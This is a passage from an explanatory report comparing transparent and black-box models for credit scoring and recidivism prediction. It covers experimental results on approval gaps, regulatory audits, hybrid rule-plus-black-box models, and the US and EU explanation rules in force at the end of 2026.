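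### The test on credit-card records

Blattner and colleagues tried both tools on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80 per cent of the files, covering over 200,000 borrowers, and tested them on the rest. The trees used 518 variables to predict who would default within two years. The researchers estimated from names and addresses who belonged to an ethnic minority. The model approved anyone with at least an 85 per cent predicted chance of repaying.

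The simple model was a regression on five variables, and the summaries also used five. The general summary used the variables that best predict repayment, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary used those that best predict whether a person belongs to a minority, such as the average credit limit on their cards.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
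|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no limits | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable regression, lender's weights | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable regression, regulator's weights | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome. Giving everyone the same prediction would produce an error of about 0.13. Compared with that baseline, the boosted trees with the targeted summary achieve nearly three-quarters of the improvement that unrestricted trees make, and the lender's simple model achieves only about half.

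The paper's introduction understates how much the simple model reduces the gap. It gives the reduction as only 1.0 point, but in the results the gap falls *to* 1.0 point with the regulator's weights. That is a reduction of about 3.5 points, almost as large as the general summary's. The simple model's main weakness is accuracy, since it removes more than half of the gap even when the lender chooses the weights and ignores the groups.

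The five-variable regression is also a weak example of a transparent model. A regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so about 85 per cent of the simple model's loss in accuracy came from dropping variables and only about 15 per cent from using a weighted sum. Even a single commercial credit score had a lower error than the five-variable regression, at 0.1031. Nobody could take in 518 weights at once, but an explainable boosting machine with thirty variables might have come much closer to the black box than the five-variable regression did. Blattner and colleagues did not test such a model or a decision tree. They report that their results hold with ten or twenty variables, but the simple model in those tests was still a regression.

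### What an audit demands of the regulator

The theory assumes that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does. In the experiment, Blattner and colleagues found the regulator's weights by building the model the regulator would prefer from the lender's records and an estimate of each borrower's group. A real regulator would need the same data and staff who could build such a model. It could then also simply count approvals by group, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

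The theory also assumes that the lender ignores inequality but doesn't try to hide it, and that the summary is an honest regression. In practice, summaries of a black box can mislead by accident or by design, as Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*.

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that regulators should check a model after the lender has built it but before anyone uses it. A ban on certain variables or types of model comes earlier, when nobody knows what the data will show. Penalties for bad results come later and may punish lenders for bad luck, such as when a recession causes defaults they could not have predicted. By contrast, regulators cannot test a loan officer's judgement in advance, because nobody can write it down in full.

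Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that such a check may take more resources than counting results afterwards. The check is also not always enough. A regulator that had approved Amsterdam's reweighted model after its tests on old applications would have needed to check it again within months, when the bias reversed.

An audit also does little for someone with a mistake in their file. It can show that a lender treats two groups similarly on average, but it would not have let Glenn Rodríguez recalculate his COMPAS score. Blattner and colleagues consider only what a regulator needs to know, so the case for a rule that applicants can check themselves doesn't depend on their theorem.

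### Barring a black box only where a transparent model matches it

Rudin proposes allowing a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only where no interpretable model performs equally well. She expects little loss from this rule because, in years of work on health, crime, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

How Rudin's rule applies depends on what "equally well" means. In the credit-card data, the boosted trees slightly outperformed even the regression on all 518 variables. If any measurable advantage counts, the rule would let the lender keep the trees. In the heart attack study, an explainable boosting machine scored 0.001 below the best black-box model, and a regulator would have to allow some margin to treat the two as equal.

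Without a stated tolerance, the rule's effect would also depend on the lender's size. Suppose a black box is one point more accurate than a scorecard, and the two disagree on a tenth of applicants. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a small lender couldn't show that its black box was better. With 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.1 points, and a national bank could show it easily. The regulator might then bar the small lender from using a model that it allows the national bank to use.

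Equally accurate models can have very different gaps between groups, so a lender could also obey Rudin's rule by replacing a black box with a tree that has a wider gap. The regulator could prevent this by comparing gaps as well as accuracy, but it would then need data on people's groups, as it would for an audit.

### Readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest

A hybrid model handles easy cases with readable rules and sends the others to a black box, like the system for placing donated kidneys. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example fitted to the Florida COMPAS data:

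1. Someone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes: predict no reoffending.
2. Someone aged 24 to 30 with more than five: predict reoffending.
3. Someone aged 30 or over with one to three: predict no reoffending.
4. Anyone else: use a random forest.

A man of 35 with no record can see exactly why he got his prediction, but a man of 22 with no record can't, because his prediction comes from the forest.

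Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how unevenly the readable rules in such models cover different groups. They calculated the percentage of each group that the rules cover, then subtracted the lowest from the highest. If the rules cover 70 per cent of white defendants and 45 per cent of black defendants, the disparity is 25 percentage points. They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods, using the COMPAS data, the 1994 census data and a larger set of employment records, and kept the most accurate.

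The disparities were substantial in nearly every setting. In some models, the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. The disparities were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of cases. On the COMPAS data, models built with one of the methods generally gave black defendants readable decisions less often than other defendants. This is probably because the rules handle people whose age and record make prediction easy, and age and record are both correlated with race.

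Two of the methods search systematically for the best rules, so a limit on the disparity could be added to the search. Capping the disparity at 5 points greatly reduced it among new cases in the COMPAS data, with little effect on accuracy and at most a few extra rules. The cap often narrowed the gaps in predictions too. In models where the rules covered most people, tightening the cap on the disparity between men and women from 25 points to 5 reduced the average gap in their rates of predicted reoffending from about 22 points to 16.

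Even under the cap, equally accurate models gave readable decisions to different people, so whether a defendant could read the reason for a prediction depended partly on which model the court chose. A model could also meet the cap by sending more of the favoured group to the black box. The methods that Jabbar Zare and colleagues adapted guard against this by requiring the rules to cover a minimum share of people overall.

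### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No general rule in US lending or EU law requires a transparent model. Several rules require explanations, which are easier to give with one.

A US lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to describe accurately the factors it actually scored and not to leave out any main reason, even one whose link with repayment looks obscure. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. The woman refused by the four-question tree might get a letter that says only "length of employment", without telling her that ten more months in her job would have changed the result.

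The commentary lets lenders choose among methods for finding the main reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If she got 2 points for time in her job and they averaged 12, while she got 15 for her debts and they averaged 18, her job is the main reason. A scorecard or an explainable boosting machine supplies these numbers directly. In boosted trees no factor has points of its own, so the lender has to estimate each factor's effect with a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation names the wrong factors, the letter breaks the rule. This gives lenders a reason to prefer transparent models without obliging them to use one. (The bureau has archived a 2023 circular about these letters, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), but the duty to give reasons comes from the regulation.)

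The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended disparate-impact claims under the Act in July. The rule rests on the argument that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other civil rights laws. The old regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed looking at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

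Lenders still can't treat people differently because of race or sex. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage lender can still face them. For this reason, a legal note on Mondaq advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

A court may strike down the new rule. NCLC, a consumer law centre, describes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks this. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second case.

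These changes weaken the practical case for auditing. Blattner and colleagues' theory assumes a regulator that wants to narrow the approval gap, but the main federal agencies have stopped pursuing such gaps under the credit law. If nobody audits, the relevant comparison in Blattner and colleagues' results is between a gap of 4.55 points with unrestricted boosted trees and 1.79 points with the lender's own simple model. The lender has little reason to choose the simple model, though, because it predicts less well.

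The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, in which a lender could offer loans to a disadvantaged group and require borrowers to share a characteristic such as race. These programmes were among the few ways a US lender could openly use group membership to help a disadvantaged group, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's better rules do. NCLC thinks the rule practically ends these programmes at for-profit lenders.

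The European Union's leading judgment on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), from February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice held that data-protection law entitles the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the score. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. If the scoring company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides what the customer may see.

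A company can meet this standard with a black box by changing the customer's data and running the model again. Publishing a model does not guarantee compliance, since a weighted sum of 137 answers would probably baffle most people. A lender with a four-question tree could comply with a few sentences.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check which dates now apply. The article requires an explanation of the decision but does not prescribe a type of model.

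Article 13 comes closer to requiring transparency. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results, but they can do much of this through instructions and supporting information. The Act's preamble also excludes systems whose rules people wrote entirely by hand, so a Dutch student rated by DUO's formula would probably have had no right to an explanation under it.
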